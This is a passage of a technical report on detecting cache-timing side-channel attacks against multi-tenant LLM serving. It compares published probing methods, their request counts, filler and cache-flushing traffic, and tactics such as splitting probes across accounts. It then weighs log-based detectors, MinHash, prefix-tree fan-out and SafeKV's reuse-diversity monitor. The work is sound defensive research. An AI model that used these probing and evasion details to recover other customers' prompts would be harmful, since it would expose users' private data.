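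Timing the same guess ten times is useful only if the cache is cleared between timings. Song and colleagues cleared it with batches of unrelated requests. Their published request total is exactly 20 times the number of guesses, so it seems to exclude those batches. If so, a real log would contain more requests than the published total.

A prober could also calibrate well before guessing any prompts, on another day or from another account. Zheng and colleagues first sampled the service to learn how response time depends on the number of cached blocks, and their timing model worked best with about 600 samples for each prompt length.

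Legitimate audits of caching produce very similar request patterns. For each test, Gu and colleagues collected 250 timings of requests that should hit the cache and 250 of requests that should miss. In their first test, for each expected hit, they sent a prompt 25 times to cache it and once more to time it. The test took 6,750 requests and almost 34 million input tokens per service. Each prompt consisted of 5,000 random letters, and the chance that two prompts shared their first 15 tokens was below one in $10^{25}$.

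Random text like this cannot match a real customer's prompt, so it reveals nothing about anyone, but it does show that somebody is studying the cache. An operator who runs isolation checks like those of Sun and colleagues or Fahey should label the test accounts so the checks don't set off the monitor.

### One-token replies, filler and cache flushing

A prober who measures the time to first token needs only the first token of each reply. Wu et al., Song et al. and Gu et al. all limited replies to a single token, which also saves money. Zheng et al. describe stopping after the first token. The operator should therefore log the output limit in the request, the number of tokens the server delivered, and when the client closed the connection. A client that asks for 500 tokens and disconnects after one looks normal if the log holds only the limit.

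PromptPeek also sends filler before and after each batch of guesses. The filler consists of groups of identical requests that end in a very unlikely token, which make a match easier to see in the order of the replies. Wang and colleagues used the same arrangement, with 20 guesses and 40 filler requests in each batch, so two-thirds of the traffic was exact duplicates. Wu and colleagues counted only the guesses, so their 148 or 306 requests per token understate the number an operator would see.

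This use of filler depends on a scheduling policy that is no longer SGLang's default. But in *Where the Savings Go*, Sun and Xiao (2026) found another use for filler on servers that take requests in order of arrival. When one request hits the cache, the requests queued behind it also finish earlier, so a prober can detect the hit by timing the filler instead of the guess. One measurement took 20 to 176 requests with one-token replies and about 17,000 to 22,000 input tokens on a busy server, but only four requests on an idle one.

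The sign of such a burst is a group of equally long prompts that arrive within a fraction of a second and each request one token. The guessed text appears only once in the burst, so a search for near-duplicate guesses finds nothing. Timestamps need to be accurate to the millisecond to show the pattern, because a per-minute count mixes the burst with ordinary traffic.

Requests meant to flush the cache look very different from those used to guess prompts. Wu and colleagues filled the GPU's memory with long requests that each began with a different token and asked for the longest possible reply. The server then discarded its older entries, and the attack started again on whatever prompts arrived next. Song and colleagues flushed their test server's cache in about five seconds with 15 unrelated requests of about 200 tokens each. A production server with more memory would require more requests.

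To look for flushing, the operator can count how many cached blocks the server evicts to make room for each account's requests. A similarity measure doesn't help, because the prompts have nothing in common. Flushing is the only pattern that other customers may notice, because their own prompts start to miss the cache and their replies take longer to begin.

The published request counts are hard to compare, partly because they leave out different things.

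| Work | What it tries to learn | Requests | Traffic left out of the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | A prompt, token by token | 18 to 306 guesses per token | Filler and flushing |
| Song and colleagues | A system prompt, token by token | About 111 per recovered token | Apparently flushing |
| Wang and colleagues | A prompt in a known field | 19 to 209 per token with the smallest model | Probably filler |
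| Zheng and colleagues | The fields of a form | About 2,900 per form without limits | Calibration |
| Gu and colleagues | Whether a service caches prompts | Up to 6,750 per test | None |
| Sun and Xiao | Whether one text is in the cache | 4 on an idle server, 20 to 176 on a busy one | None |

### Semantic caches and retrieved documents

In a semantic cache, probes can be paraphrases. Song and colleagues tested whether another user had asked about a particular person with a particular medical condition. They detected 81.4% of the cases with one request and 95.4% with five differently worded requests, while the average false-positive rate rose only from 4.5% to 5.6%. Self-caching is a bigger problem for the prober in a semantic cache, because one stored paraphrase can match the next despite the different wording. They therefore used requests that were not too similar to each other and cleared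 the cache after each round with 1,000 unrelated requests, which are much easier to spot than the five probes.

Yan and Zhang describe a more conspicuous kind of probing, in which someone sends a rapid burst of almost identically worded questions, each about a different candidate. The semantic-cache version of Mirage checks for both signs together, a cluster of similar questions and a different person or thing in each. It delayed no innocent requests in two test workloads, one of paraphrases and the other of questions on diverse topics. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because neither workload seems to combine the two signs. The paraphrases keep to one subject, and the diverse questions are not similar. Innocent requests can show both signs, as when a clinic clerk asks the same question about forty patients.

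The semantic attack by Zheng and colleagues probed for the topics of other people's legal questions, with each new question chosen to differ from the earlier ones. It identified the topic in 43% to 100% of cases, depending on the area of law. A rule that looks for dense clusters of similar questions would probably miss this attack, although the questions might cover more areas of law than one client is likely to need.

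Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) systems look up documents and insert them into the prompt. Some can reuse the stored computation for a document even when it isn't at the start of the prompt. *Agent-Assisted Side-Channel Attacks on Non-Prefix KV Cache in RAG* (2026) presents SpliceLeak, an attack on such caches. In two of its three scenarios, a commercial model, Gemini 3 Pro, acts as the attacker's extraction agent. Requests written by a model are likely to vary more in wording than a filled-in template, and the text they share may sit in the middle of the prompt. For these systems, the log should record which documents, or parts of documents, each request retrieved. Many differently worded requests that keep retrieving the same few passages are worth investigating.

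### Innocent traffic that looks the same

Each pattern has harmless explanations, and for most services these will be far more common than probing.

| Pattern | Log fields needed | Innocent traffic with the same pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Many near-duplicates in a short time | Account, arrival time, prompt length, block hashes | Data extraction over a template, model evaluations |
| One field steps through values | Position of the first difference, value in each template field | Invoice processing, customers comparing dates or places |
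| Prompts grow by a token or word | Order of requests, length shared with earlier ones, number of alternatives at each length | Autocomplete, agent loops, long chats |
| Exact repeats, alone or next to a changing request | Hash of the whole prompt, cached-token count, time since the last copy | Retries, health checks, latency benchmarks, cache audits |
| One-token replies or early disconnection | Output limit, tokens delivered, time of disconnection | Classification, safety checks, users who press "stop" |
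| Batches of filler | Arrival time in milliseconds, prompt length, output limit | Load tests, batches of documents to classify |
| Bursts of long, unrelated prompts | Input tokens, evictions caused by each account, other tenants' hit rates | Overnight summarising, loading a document archive |
| Paraphrases about different people or things | Embedding, names mentioned, semantic-cache hits | Support staff, researchers comparing companies |

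Prompts overlap with earlier ones so often that overlap alone is almost useless as a sign of probing. In the workloads that *DualMap* (2026) used to test a system for distributing requests, 48% of conversation requests and 76% of tool and agent requests shared at least half of their prompt with an earlier request. An alert on any prompt that mostly repeats the opening of an earlier one would therefore flag about three-quarters of that tool and agent traffic.

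Prompts in an agent loop grow much like those in a successful search, because the agent calls a tool, adds the result to its prompt, and sends the whole prompt again. Autocomplete can look even more like token-by-token guessing, because it may send a slightly longer prompt after every word and ask for only a few tokens back. If the user replaces a word, the log contains two alternatives at the same position.

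Some harmless jobs combine these patterns. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) identifies which model is running behind a service by sending identical prompts many times and comparing the single-token answers. It does not try to recover other customers' prompts, but cache hits were reported for 13.4% of its requests. *Prefix Probing* (2025) detects harmful content by comparing the probabilities a model assigns to a fixed set of prefixes, and it relies on prefix caching to reduce computation. Exact repeats and one-token replies are therefore weak evidence of probing, even when they occur together.

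Sun and Xiao make a more general objection in *Where the Savings Go*. Some customers classify long documents in batches and ask for one token per document. A prober can send a batch that looks just like theirs, with the guess hidden in one of the documents. Any rule based on timing, lengths, settings and accounts but not cache hits will block honest customers as often as the prober. Their argument assumes that the prober knows what such batches look like and has a suitable account, which won't always be true. But it is still a good reason to record which requests hit the cache and whose blocks they hit.

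### Combinations that are more telling

The most useful combinations of signals show that an account's next request depends on what it finds in the cache. A company extracting data from ten thousand invoices works through the whole list whether or not its requests hit the cache. A prober looking for one value can stop or move on to the next field once a request hits another tenant's block.

Suppose the travel assistant runs on a cache that matches single tokens. One account, probably a travel agency, asks for an August itinerary in each of 50 cities and reads every answer. A second account tries 23 cities, takes one token from each reply, and stops at Orlando, the only city that hits another customer's entry. It then keeps Orlando and tries the months from January, stopping at August, again the only such hit. The second account sent 31 requests, fewer than the first, but both of its searches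 ended at a hit.

A rough calculation shows how much that adds. If the order of an innocent account's requests had nothing to do with the cache, the only cross-tenant hit would come last in a series of 23 with probability 1/23, and in a series of eight with probability 1/8. Both would happen with probability

$$\frac{1}{23} \times \frac{1}{8} = \frac{1}{184}.$$

Among 10,000 innocent accounts that sent two such series, about 54 would match by chance. The real number could be higher, since customers tend to stop searching when they find something they like, and other customers often like the same places. The sign is therefore much stronger for account numbers or patients' names than for popular holiday destinations. It is also untested, because the attack papers measured how well probing works but did not measure how often innocent customers happen to stop at a hit.

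When an account's prompts grow longer, trying many alternatives at one length and then continuing from only one of them can signal probing. A chat or an ordinary agent loop adds text without first trying dozens of alternatives. Some agents explore several continuations and keep the best, but they normally need to read the answers to choose. There are few innocent explanations if the account received one token per alternative and continued from the one that hit another tenant's cached block.

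Flushing the cache and then guessing prompts is stronger evidence of probing than either pattern alone. PromptPeek alternates between a burst of long, unrelated prompts, a short wait for new victims, and a series of short near-duplicates. A company loading its archive also sends long, unrelated prompts, and one filling in a template sends near-duplicates, but an account that keeps switching between the two and has no use for the answers to either is much harder to explain as ordinary use.

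Another good sign of probing is a series of requests that vary in one detail, such as an account number, sent alongside a nearly constant request that is known to miss the cache. A latency benchmark would not need to try different account numbers, and an extraction job would not need to keep resending a known miss. High volume adds little to the evidence from near-duplicate requests, since any large batch job has both.

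A prober can spread any of these combinations across several accounts. In *Where the Savings Go*, for example, the guess and the filler may come from different accounts. The operator should therefore also group requests by shared opening or template, regardless of sender. If eight accounts each try one month for the same trip, each request looks unremarkable individually, but together they form the same series as if one account had tried all eight months.

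## Measuring near-duplicates and single-field changes in request logs

To find near-duplicates in a log, an operator needs to measure how much text two requests share, which a method from web search and data cleaning can do. The monitor removes text common to every request to an application, splits the rest into short overlapping runs of tokens, and calculates what share of those runs two requests have in common. It then groups similar requests by account and time, aligns them, and records which positions vary and how many values each one takes.

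### Stripping the preamble and measuring overlap

Jaccard similarity is the number of items two sets share, divided by the number of different items in both sets together:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

Here the items are runs of five consecutive tokens. A 60-token prompt contains 56 of them. Changing one token in the middle alters the five runs that include it, so the old and new prompts share 51 runs out of 61 different ones. Their similarity is 51/61, or 0.84. More generally, if a prompt has $N$ runs of $w$ tokens and the change replaces a field of $f$ adjacent tokens, away from either end, then

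$$J = \frac{N - (w+f-1)}{N + (w+f-1)}.$$

For a three-token account number in the same 60-token prompt, this gives 49/63, or 0.78.

Long shared text pushes the similarity score towards 1, even for unrelated requests. Changing one token in a 2,000-token prompt leaves a similarity of 0.995. If an application puts 2,000 tokens of instructions before 60 tokens from the customer, two customers whose own text has nothing in common still share 1,996 of 2,116 runs. Their similarity is 0.94, higher than the 0.84 for a real near-duplicate. Unless the monitor removes the instructions before comparing requests, every user of the application will look like a prober.

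The application that builds the prompts can strip its own preamble exactly. A gateway without access to the preamble can strip the opening blocks that many unrelated accounts send. Either way, the monitor should remove only text that is the same for everybody, because a preamble can also contain the fields a prober would vary. In the customer-support tool that Pennas and colleagues describe, for example, the hidden preamble includes the customer's name and account number. In a chat, the monitor should also strip the earlier turns, since otherwise each request looks like a near-duplicate of the one before it.

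Five-token runs work badly for very short prompts. If each word of "build me a vacation itinerary for Orlando in August" is one token, the sentence has only five runs. Changing the month alters one of them and gives a similarity of 0.67, but changing the city alters three and gives 0.25. With two-token runs the scores are 0.78 and 0.60, which are easier to use. But pairs of words recur by chance in longer texts, so an operator may need different run lengths for different applications.

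### Estimating similarity with MinHash

Ten thousand requests make almost 50 million pairs, too many to compare run by run. MinHash avoids this by replacing each prompt's runs with a short signature. According to the lecture notes *Algorithms for Massive Data* (2023), Andrei Broder invented the technique in 1997, and the AltaVista search engine used it to remove duplicate web pages from its results.

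A hash function gives each run an effectively random number, and the monitor keeps only the smallest number for each prompt. Every run that appears in either of two prompts is equally likely to get the smallest number overall. The two prompts have the same minimum only if the run with that number appears in both, which happens with probability $J$. With $k$ different hash functions, the fraction of matching minimums estimates $J$.

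The number of matches follows a binomial distribution, as *ProbMinHash* (2019) explains, so the standard error of the estimate is

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{J(1-J)}{k}}.$$

With 128 hashes, the error is 0.033 at a true similarity of 0.84 and reaches its maximum of 0.044 at a similarity of 0.5. *SomaliWeb v1* (2026) used 64 hashes to remove duplicates from a collection of Somali web pages. With 64 hashes, the largest error is 0.0625.

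An error of 0.033 matters when the true similarity is close to the threshold. If the monitor keeps only pairs with an estimated similarity of at least 0.8, it will miss about one in seven of the pairs whose true similarity is 0.84. It is better to accept estimates down to about 0.7 and then calculate the exact similarity for the pairs that pass. SomaliWeb also checked its candidate pairs exactly. Adding hashes reduces the error slowly. *DafnyBench* (2024), a benchmark for software verification, used 250 hashes to find duplicate programs, which would cut the error from 0.033 to 0.023 for almost twice the work. The work grows with the number of hashes times the number of runs, as *SuperMinHash* (2017) notes, so a 60-token prompt needs about 7,200 hash calculations at 128 hashes.

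The monitor still needs a way to find similar signatures without comparing all pairs. It can split each signature into $b$ bands of $r$ numbers and look up each band in a table. Two requests become candidates if at least one whole band matches, which happens with probability

$$P = 1 - (1 - J^r)^b.$$

With 16 bands of eight numbers, the lookup finds 98.7% of pairs with a similarity of 0.84. It also returns 6% of pairs with a similarity of 0.5 and 0.1% of those at 0.3, and the exact check removes these less similar pairs.

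### Grouping requests and counting the values

The monitor next collects similar requests from one account into groups. It should compare each new request with a fixed member of the group, such as the first. If it compares only with the latest member, a long conversation that drifts between subjects can end up as a single group.

The time window should be at least as long as cache entries last, which on some hosted services is up to 24 hours. Someone searching for a cached prompt has to find it before the server discards it, so this window covers the whole search unless the victim keeps renewing the entry. Overlapping the windows avoids missing a series that starts just before one window ends. A second pass can group requests by template across all accounts to find a search split among several of them.

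When only one field changes, the monitor finds the longest prefix and longest suffix that two requests share, and the field is the text between them. If several fields change, it needs a full alignment that allows for insertions and deletions, as a diff tool does, because names and numbers can differ in length. The aligned requests form a table with one row per request and one column per position. In 40 requests to a bank's assistant, the columns for "Show transactions for account" might each contain one value, while the account number column contains 40 and the month column contains one. A long number may span several tokens, so the monitor should merge neighbouring columns that vary before it counts values.

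An application that knows its own template can skip the signatures and the alignment. It can split each request into fields and run a counter like this one:

```
seen = {}                        # a new, empty table for each window

for request in log:
    fields = split_by_template(request)      # preamble removed
    for i in range(len(fields)):
        rest   = keyed_hash(fields without fields[i])
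        value  = keyed_hash(fields[i])
        series = (request.account, request.template, i, rest)
        seen[series].add(value)
        if len(seen[series]) > limit[request.template, i]:
            flag(series)
```

For each field, the counter groups requests that match in every other field and counts the distinct values of that field in each group. The table stores keyed hashes, like those used for the tenants' salts, instead of the values themselves.

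In the travel assistant example from the previous section, one account asked about August in 50 cities, and the other tried 23 cities and then eight months. The counter gives the first account, probably a travel agency, a city series of 50. If the second account's city requests were all for January, the counter gives it a city series of 23 and a month series of eight. A limit on the count alone would flag the first account before the second. The counter is useful for finding series to examine, and the cache hits within each series help to tell the two accounts apart.

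Zheng and colleagues' attack on a six-field medical form would defeat this version of the counter, because it puts random values in the later fields, which leaves only one value in each series. To catch it, the monitor can keep a second count that ignores everything after field $i$ and groups requests only by the fields before it. This is closer to how a prefix cache matches prompts, but it produces more false alarms. For example, a clinic's requests for many different patients would all count towards the first field, even if they had nothing else in common.

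### Counting branches in the prefix tree

A prefix cache already organizes prompts so that this kind of branching is visible. Its keys are chained block hashes, which give every block one parent, so prompts that start alike form a tree. When two requests from one account first differ at some block, their two versions of that block are children of the same parent.

Each time a request leaves a path that the account has used before, the operator can log the account, the parent's key, the child's key and whether the child was in the cache. For each parent, the operator can then compute the account's fan-out and miss share. The fan-out is the number of distinct children the account requested in the window. The miss share is the fraction of those children that were not in the cache when the account first requested them. Repeat requests should not count, since they hit the account's own copy.

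If someone tries 40 account numbers and stops at the first hit, the fan-out is 40 and the miss share is 39/40, or 0.975. An ordinary chat has a fan-out of one at nearly every parent, because each turn continues a single history. But a company processing 10,000 invoices could have a fan-out of 10,000 and a miss share of 1, so high fan-out is only a reason to look more closely, and a high miss share adds little on its own. Pennas and colleagues cite earlier work in which requests shared a prefix with others from the same user in 9 to 60% of cases. Even at the top of that range, many honest requests would miss. It is more useful to examine accounts that have many misses and an occasional hit on a block that another tenant created.

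The tree measures branching at the level at which the cache can leak, and the engine has already computed the hashes. But block size limits what the tree shows. In a tree with 16-token blocks, the travel assistant's city and month fall in the same block, so the second account's 31 requests appear as 30 children under one parent, with Orlando in January requested twice. In a tree that matches single tokens, the same requests appear as 23 cities under one parent and eight months under another.

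The parent where the preamble ends is the hardest to judge. Every new conversation that starts differently adds a child there, so an account with 200 conversations a day might have a fan-out of nearly 200 without any probing. Guesses at the customer's first words also add children there, so the operator needs the field counter or MinHash to see whether the children resemble each other.

The monitor should write these events to a separate log, because the live tree loses branches whenever the engine evicts blocks. The tree also does not record guesses too short to fill a block, but this is harmless in a cache like vLLM's, where such guesses cannot produce a cache hit.

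Mirage, Yan and Zhang's defence, relies on a similar count. But nobody seems to have published typical fan-outs for ordinary accounts, so operators have to collect a baseline from their own traffic.

### What each measure costs and misses

Edit distance and embedding similarity are the main alternatives to token runs. Edit distance is the smallest number of tokens that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one prompt into another. It is 1 when a single token changes, however short the prompt. Embedding similarity compares two requests by meaning, as a semantic cache does.

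| Measure | Cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Token runs with MinHash | About 7,200 hash calculations for a 60-token prompt, then table lookups | Rewording, changes in very short prompts, and the position of the change |
| Edit distance | About 3,600 steps for two 60-token prompts, 4 million for two 2,000-token prompts | Rewording, and sentences that move to another place |
| Embedding similarity | One run of a small model per request, then a search for the nearest earlier requests | Which field changed, and often whether any field changed at all |
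| Fan-out in the prefix tree | Almost nothing beyond the log entry | Semantic caches, and similarity between children of the same parent |

Edit distance is too slow to run on a whole log. Comparing every pair among 10,000 prompts of 60 tokens would take about 180 billion steps. Running it only within a group of 40 requests that MinHash has already found takes fewer than three million steps and also gives the positions of the changes.

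Embeddings work poorly for monitoring block caches and radix trees. Two requests that differ only in the account number have almost the same meaning, so their embeddings may barely differ, which makes a new guess hard to tell from an exact repeat. Embeddings are more useful for monitoring a semantic cache, where paraphrases matter. The monitor should use the same embeddings as the cache so that both treat the same requests as similar.

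To limit heavy computation to a small part of the traffic, an operator with a prefix cache could first measure fan-out for all accounts, then run MinHash only on those with the highest fan-out. Edit distance can then locate the changing fields within each group of near-duplicates.

### Keeping the monitoring log from becoming a second leak

A log of full prompts would contain far more than a prober could learn from response times. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) warns that storing users' queries for longer than necessary creates a privacy risk, and its detector for image classifiers stores a compact encoding of each image instead. Most of the counts described here need only the account, time, template, hashes of the fields or runs, and number of cached tokens.

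Ordinary hashes give little protection to short fields. Anyone who obtains the log can hash all $10^8$ eight-digit account numbers within minutes and see which ones match. With a keyed hash, they would also need the key, which the operator should keep on a different system. The cache's own block hashes have the same weakness unless they already depend on a secret. If they don't, the monitor should put them through the keyed hash before logging them. For MinHash signatures, the operator can derive the hash functions from the key.

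*Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) uses this approach to protect image classifiers. It stores 50 hashes per image, made with a secret random value, and needs about two gigabytes for a million queries. The paper suggests deleting the hashes and changing the secret about once a day. A MinHash signature of 128 eight-byte numbers takes about half as much space per query.

Hashes made with different keys cannot be compared, so a search that runs across midnight, when the key changes, would appear as two shorter ones. The operator can avoid this by starting a new key every day and keeping each key for two days, so that two keys are always in use. Any two requests less than 24 hours apart then share at least one key. The monitor has to hash everything twice. After two days, the operator deletes the old key and its hashes and keeps only daily totals per account.

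A 48-hour limit is long enough to detect a search for an entry that lasts at most a day, but too short to reveal slower behaviour. For example, a daily check for one public document would never produce more than two or three matching hashes. To see that pattern, the operator would need to keep whole-prompt hashes for longer, but anyone who obtained both the hashes and the key could then check whether a particular document had passed through the service in the past month.

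Keyed hashes also reveal which values are common and when they recur, because equal values produce equal hashes. Using a separate key for each tenant limits the damage if one key leaks, but it interferes with counting across accounts. Eight accounts that all ask about August would produce eight different hashes and look like a search through eight months. *PrivMin* (2017) proposes a differentially private version of MinHash, which uses randomness to limit how much a signature can reveal about its input but makes the similarity estimates less accurate.

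Monitoring is harder to reconcile with a zero-retention contract, in which a provider promises a customer not to keep prompts or replies after serving a request. The provider calculates a keyed hash from the prompt and can use it to test whether the customer sent a particular text, even though the hash is not the prompt itself. Keeping the hash may break the promise, depending on the contract's wording, so the provider should settle the question with the customer before logging anything. Counters kept only in memory and deleted after an hour may be acceptable where a log on disk is not, but they would miss searches spread over a longer period and leave little evidence to examine after an alert.

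Isolation is simpler for most of these customers. Once a customer has its own salt, there is no cross-tenant probing to look for on that account. Customers who insist on zero retention are also likely to have the most sensitive prompts, and they have the least reason to share a cache.

Operators can't copy the log fields needed to detect cache probing from general guidance on LLM security. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists fourteen categories of threat and argues that operators should match each one to specific log data. The list includes cache-key collisions as a way for one user's data to reach another, but it mentions side channels only as a way to steal the model.

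### Evidence from detectors that use query history

Researchers have tested several detectors that compare each query with earlier ones, most of them built to stop model extraction or query-based adversarial attacks. In model extraction, an attacker sends thousands of queries and trains a copy of the model on the answers. In a query-based adversarial attack, the attacker repeatedly makes small changes to an image until a classifier mislabels it. None of the researchers tested their detector on cache probing, so the detection rates below do not show how well these detectors would find it.

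*PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018), an early attempt to detect model extraction, measured the distances between one client's successive queries. It raised an alarm when these distances did not follow the normal distribution expected in ordinary use. The method detected all the extraction attacks known at the time, with no false positives, but it relied on those attacks combining natural images with artificial ones. According to *D-ADD* (2025), which proposes a different defence, PRADA is insensitive to several later attacks that do not fit its assumptions.

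Chen and colleagues built a detector for adversarial attacks that keeps a history for each account and calculates the average distance from a new image to the 50 most similar earlier ones. They set the threshold so that 0.1% of ordinary training images would trigger it. One attack averaged 325,200 queries and set off 6,377 detections, while another averaged 14,720 queries and set off 288.

Both results come to about 51 queries per detection. The detector needs 50 earlier queries before it can compare anything, and it clears its history after each alarm, so it was raising alarms about as fast as its design allowed. A cache prober who needs only 31 requests, or even one, would finish before such a detector could raise an alarm.

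Blacklight detects attacks much sooner. It hashes overlapping runs of pixels, much as the method above hashes runs of tokens, and flags an image if more than 25 of its 50 hashes match those of any earlier image from any account. Li and colleagues ran five attacks against classifiers for four image tasks. Blacklight detected all five, four of them after an average of two to seven queries, and its false positive rate was below 0.1%. When it rejected the queries it flagged, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries.

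Because Blacklight deletes its records daily, Li and colleagues also considered an attacker who stops at each rejection and resumes after the next deletion. The fastest attack would then take 1,092 days. This delay protects an image classifier because the attack needs over a thousand queries, but it would not protect a cache from someone who needs only one request to confirm a guess.

In *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, Feng, Hooda and colleagues (2023) designed attacks that adapt to the defence. These raised the success rate from almost 0% to almost 100% against four detectors, including Blacklight and the one by Chen and colleagues. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) aims to rely less on similarity by also tracking how the classifier's answers change over a series of queries. It reports a detection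 rate of 100%, but with 6% false positives. A monitor for cache probing could similarly combine near-duplicates with the order of hits and misses.

The low false-positive rates for images are unlikely to carry over to text. Honest users of an image classifier rarely send many similar images, but those of language models often send similar requests (*Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking*, 2026). For example, when Liu, Guo and Dong applied PRADA's original method to text queries in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026), it raised alarms on 51.6% of innocent users and 49.0% of attackers.

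Liu and colleagues built a detector that examines traffic in windows of 1,500 queries. It turns each query into an embedding and compares the window with samples of past innocent traffic using maximum mean discrepancy, a statistic that rises when queries are more similar within each set than between the two sets. The researchers set the threshold at the 95th percentile of scores from comparing innocent samples with each other, so they did not need examples of attacks.

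Across 14 pairings of attack queries with normal ones, the detector flagged 0.3% of windows with no attack queries and every window containing only attack queries. It flagged 93.7% of windows with 10% attack queries and 59.0% of those with 5%. When windows held only 100 queries, it flagged just 1.2% of those with 5% attack queries. The 31 requests in the travel example would make up about 2% of a 1,500-query window, less than the smallest share that Liu and colleagues tested. They would also be about the same subject as the application's other requests, so they might hardly change the statistic.

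The reference traffic also has to be free of attack queries. When they made up 5% of it, the detector flagged 62.7% of attack-free windows and only 0.3% of windows with the same proportion of attack queries. An operator who takes a baseline from months of unexamined logs could therefore end up with a monitor that treats probing as normal.

AdvGuard, described in *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, October 2026), comes closest to the problem of finding related guesses in a stream of text. It was designed to stop people from getting a model to reveal its hidden instructions in its replies. A classifier first checks each query on its own. AdvGuard then links the query to the most similar earlier one in the same session, if the two are similar enough, so that repeated attempts form a growing cluster. A statistical test picks out clusters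 with an unusually high total similarity, and a small neural network uses each cluster's shape to classify it as an attack or not.

In mixed traffic, AdvGuard detected between 91% and 100% of attack queries, flagged up to 3.4% of innocent ones, and added 33 milliseconds per query on average. On WildChat, a collection of real conversations, its last stage reduced false positives from 6.7% to 3.2%. This suggests that the way similar requests connect can provide information that a simple count loses. However, one query in ten came from an attack in these tests, a far higher share than most operators should expect. If attacks were rarer, a larger share of the alarms would be false.

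Its design would also need changes to detect cache probing. Nayan and colleagues do not consider attacks that use side channels or cooperation between accounts. The first classifier looks for attempts to extract instructions, and a request for an August itinerary does not resemble such an attempt. The cluster analysis starts only when a cluster contains 30 queries, and by then the prober in the travel example would have one request left to send.

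## Tracking who reuses each cached block

Request logs record what each account sent. For every cached block, the serving engine can also record which tenant's request created it, which tenants hit it later, and when. A monitor can then separate cross-tenant hits from an account's hits on its own text. In the travel example, only the cache records show that the search ended at a city another customer had already asked about.

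Two research systems, SafeKV and CacheSolidarity, track who reuses each cached block. When a block's use looks suspicious, they stop sharing that block or the text that follows it.

### Building the record

vLLM can publish a stream of cache events, although the feature is off by default. When a request adds blocks to the cache, the engine sends an event with each block's hash, the extra values that went into the hash, and an identifier for the session behind the request. vLLM can send the same kind of event when a request reuses cached blocks, so that a gateway or monitor can learn about the reuse. Another event reports blocks that the engine has removed.

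A monitor can turn this stream into a table with one row per live block. If an event has a hash that is not in the table, the monitor records the tenant as the creator of a new block. An event for a hash that is already in the table counts as a hit. A removal event closes the block's row.

This bookkeeping can go wrong in several ways. Events for new and reused blocks look the same, so a monitor that misses a block's removal will count its next creation as a hit. vLLM also doesn't merge identical blocks. If two tenants send the same new text at the same moment, both requests compute and store it, and the later event looks like a cross-tenant hit even though neither request hit the cache. The monitor can resolve such cases by checking each request's cached-token count. The session identifier names only the request that triggered the event and, according to vLLM, does not mean exclusive ownership.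 The monitor therefore has to match sessions to tenants and needs a rule for who counts as a block's creator.

The event stream also needs protection, because it carries cache salts in readable form and its publisher accepts connections on every network interface by default. Anyone who could read the stream would learn who reuses which blocks without having to time requests.

vLLM also has an optional collector that samples blocks and notes when each one appeared and when requests used it. Judging by vLLM's *kv cache metrics*, it stores times but no tenants. It can help an operator find out how long blocks survive, and therefore how long a monitoring window should be.

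Records of who created each block can get lost in larger installations, where many servers share cached blocks through a common storage tier. *Preserving Provenance in Shared KV Caches for LLM Serving* (2026) found that such a tier may identify entries only by their tokens and some general details of the model. In that case, the tier drops the salt that kept tenants apart on each server, and in the paper's tests timing alone identified 93% of prompts. A monitor on one server also may not be able to tell which tenant created a block that arrives from the common tier. The paper fixes this by including the missing details in the tier's keys, which changed the latency of hits by no more than 0.34 milliseconds.

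### SafeKV and the reuse diversity ratio

SafeKV, the system by Chu and colleagues that shares only text its classifier labels safe, extends SGLang's radix tree. It adds two fields to each node, one recording the tenant who created the node and one marking it as private or shared. A lookup checks these fields at every node along the prompt's path. If it reaches a private node that belongs to another tenant, it stops, and the server computes the rest of the prompt.

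Because the classifier sometimes clears a sensitive block by mistake, SafeKV also has a mechanism called Safeguard, which watches how tenants use shared blocks. It calculates the reuse diversity ratio (RDR), which is the number of distinct tenants that used block $b$ in a time window, $u_b$, divided by the block's hits in that window, $h_b$:

$$\mathrm{RDR}_b = \frac{u_b}{h_b}.$$

If every hit comes from a different tenant, the RDR is 1. If one tenant makes all the hits, it is $1/h_b$ and approaches zero as the hits accumulate. Safeguard works in four steps:

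1. Each time a request hits the block, Safeguard adds one to the hit count. If the tenant is new in this window, it also adds one to the tenant count.
2. It calculates the RDR and compares it with a threshold. It also keeps the counts from the previous window.
3. If the block meets the trigger condition, Safeguard changes it from shared to private. From then on, only the creator can hit it.
4. The block goes back to the classifier for another check.

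Chu and colleagues tested Safeguard with five-second windows against an attacker who kept sending requests for one target prefix. For each window, they measured how well response times separated hits from misses, using the area under the ROC curve (AUC). Here, the AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen miss takes longer than a randomly chosen hit, so 0.5 means that timing is no better than guessing. Without Safeguard, the AUC stayed high throughout the test. With Safeguard, it fell to about 0.5 after the trigger and stayed there while the probing continued.

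This result is good evidence that demotion removes the timing signal, but weak evidence that it does so early enough. Until demotion was triggered, the attacker could still tell hits from misses, and someone who wants to confirm a single value needs only one hit. The test also used an attacker who repeats the same request, which makes a low RDR likely. A real prober has little reason to repeat requests because of cache pollution, and one who tries each value once will leave far fewer hits on any one block.

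### Two opposite triggers

The SafeKV paper describes the trigger condition in two opposite ways. In the design section, Safeguard demotes a block when its RDR rises above a threshold even though only about one tenant had used it before. In the security analysis, it demotes a block when the RDR stays below a threshold for several windows in a row. The test used a falling RDR. When Pennas and colleagues rebuilt SafeKV for a comparison, they also looked for blocks that only a few users access repeatedly.

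A low-RDR rule flags one account that keeps hitting the same block, while a high-RDR rule flags a block that had only one user until many accounts suddenly began to hit it. Probing from a pool of accounts can produce the second pattern, but so can a document that a company has just sent to all its staff.

Four examples show how differently the two rules behave. A creator's first request computes the block and does not count as a hit.

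| Use of the block in one window | Tenants | Hits | RDR | Hits by tenants other than the creator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One prober hits it 60 times and its owner twice | 2 | 62 | 0.03 | 60 |
| 400 users share a popular prompt | 400 | 1,000 | 0.40 | At least 399 |
| One customer runs a batch job over its own text | 1 | 5,000 | 0.0002 | 0 |
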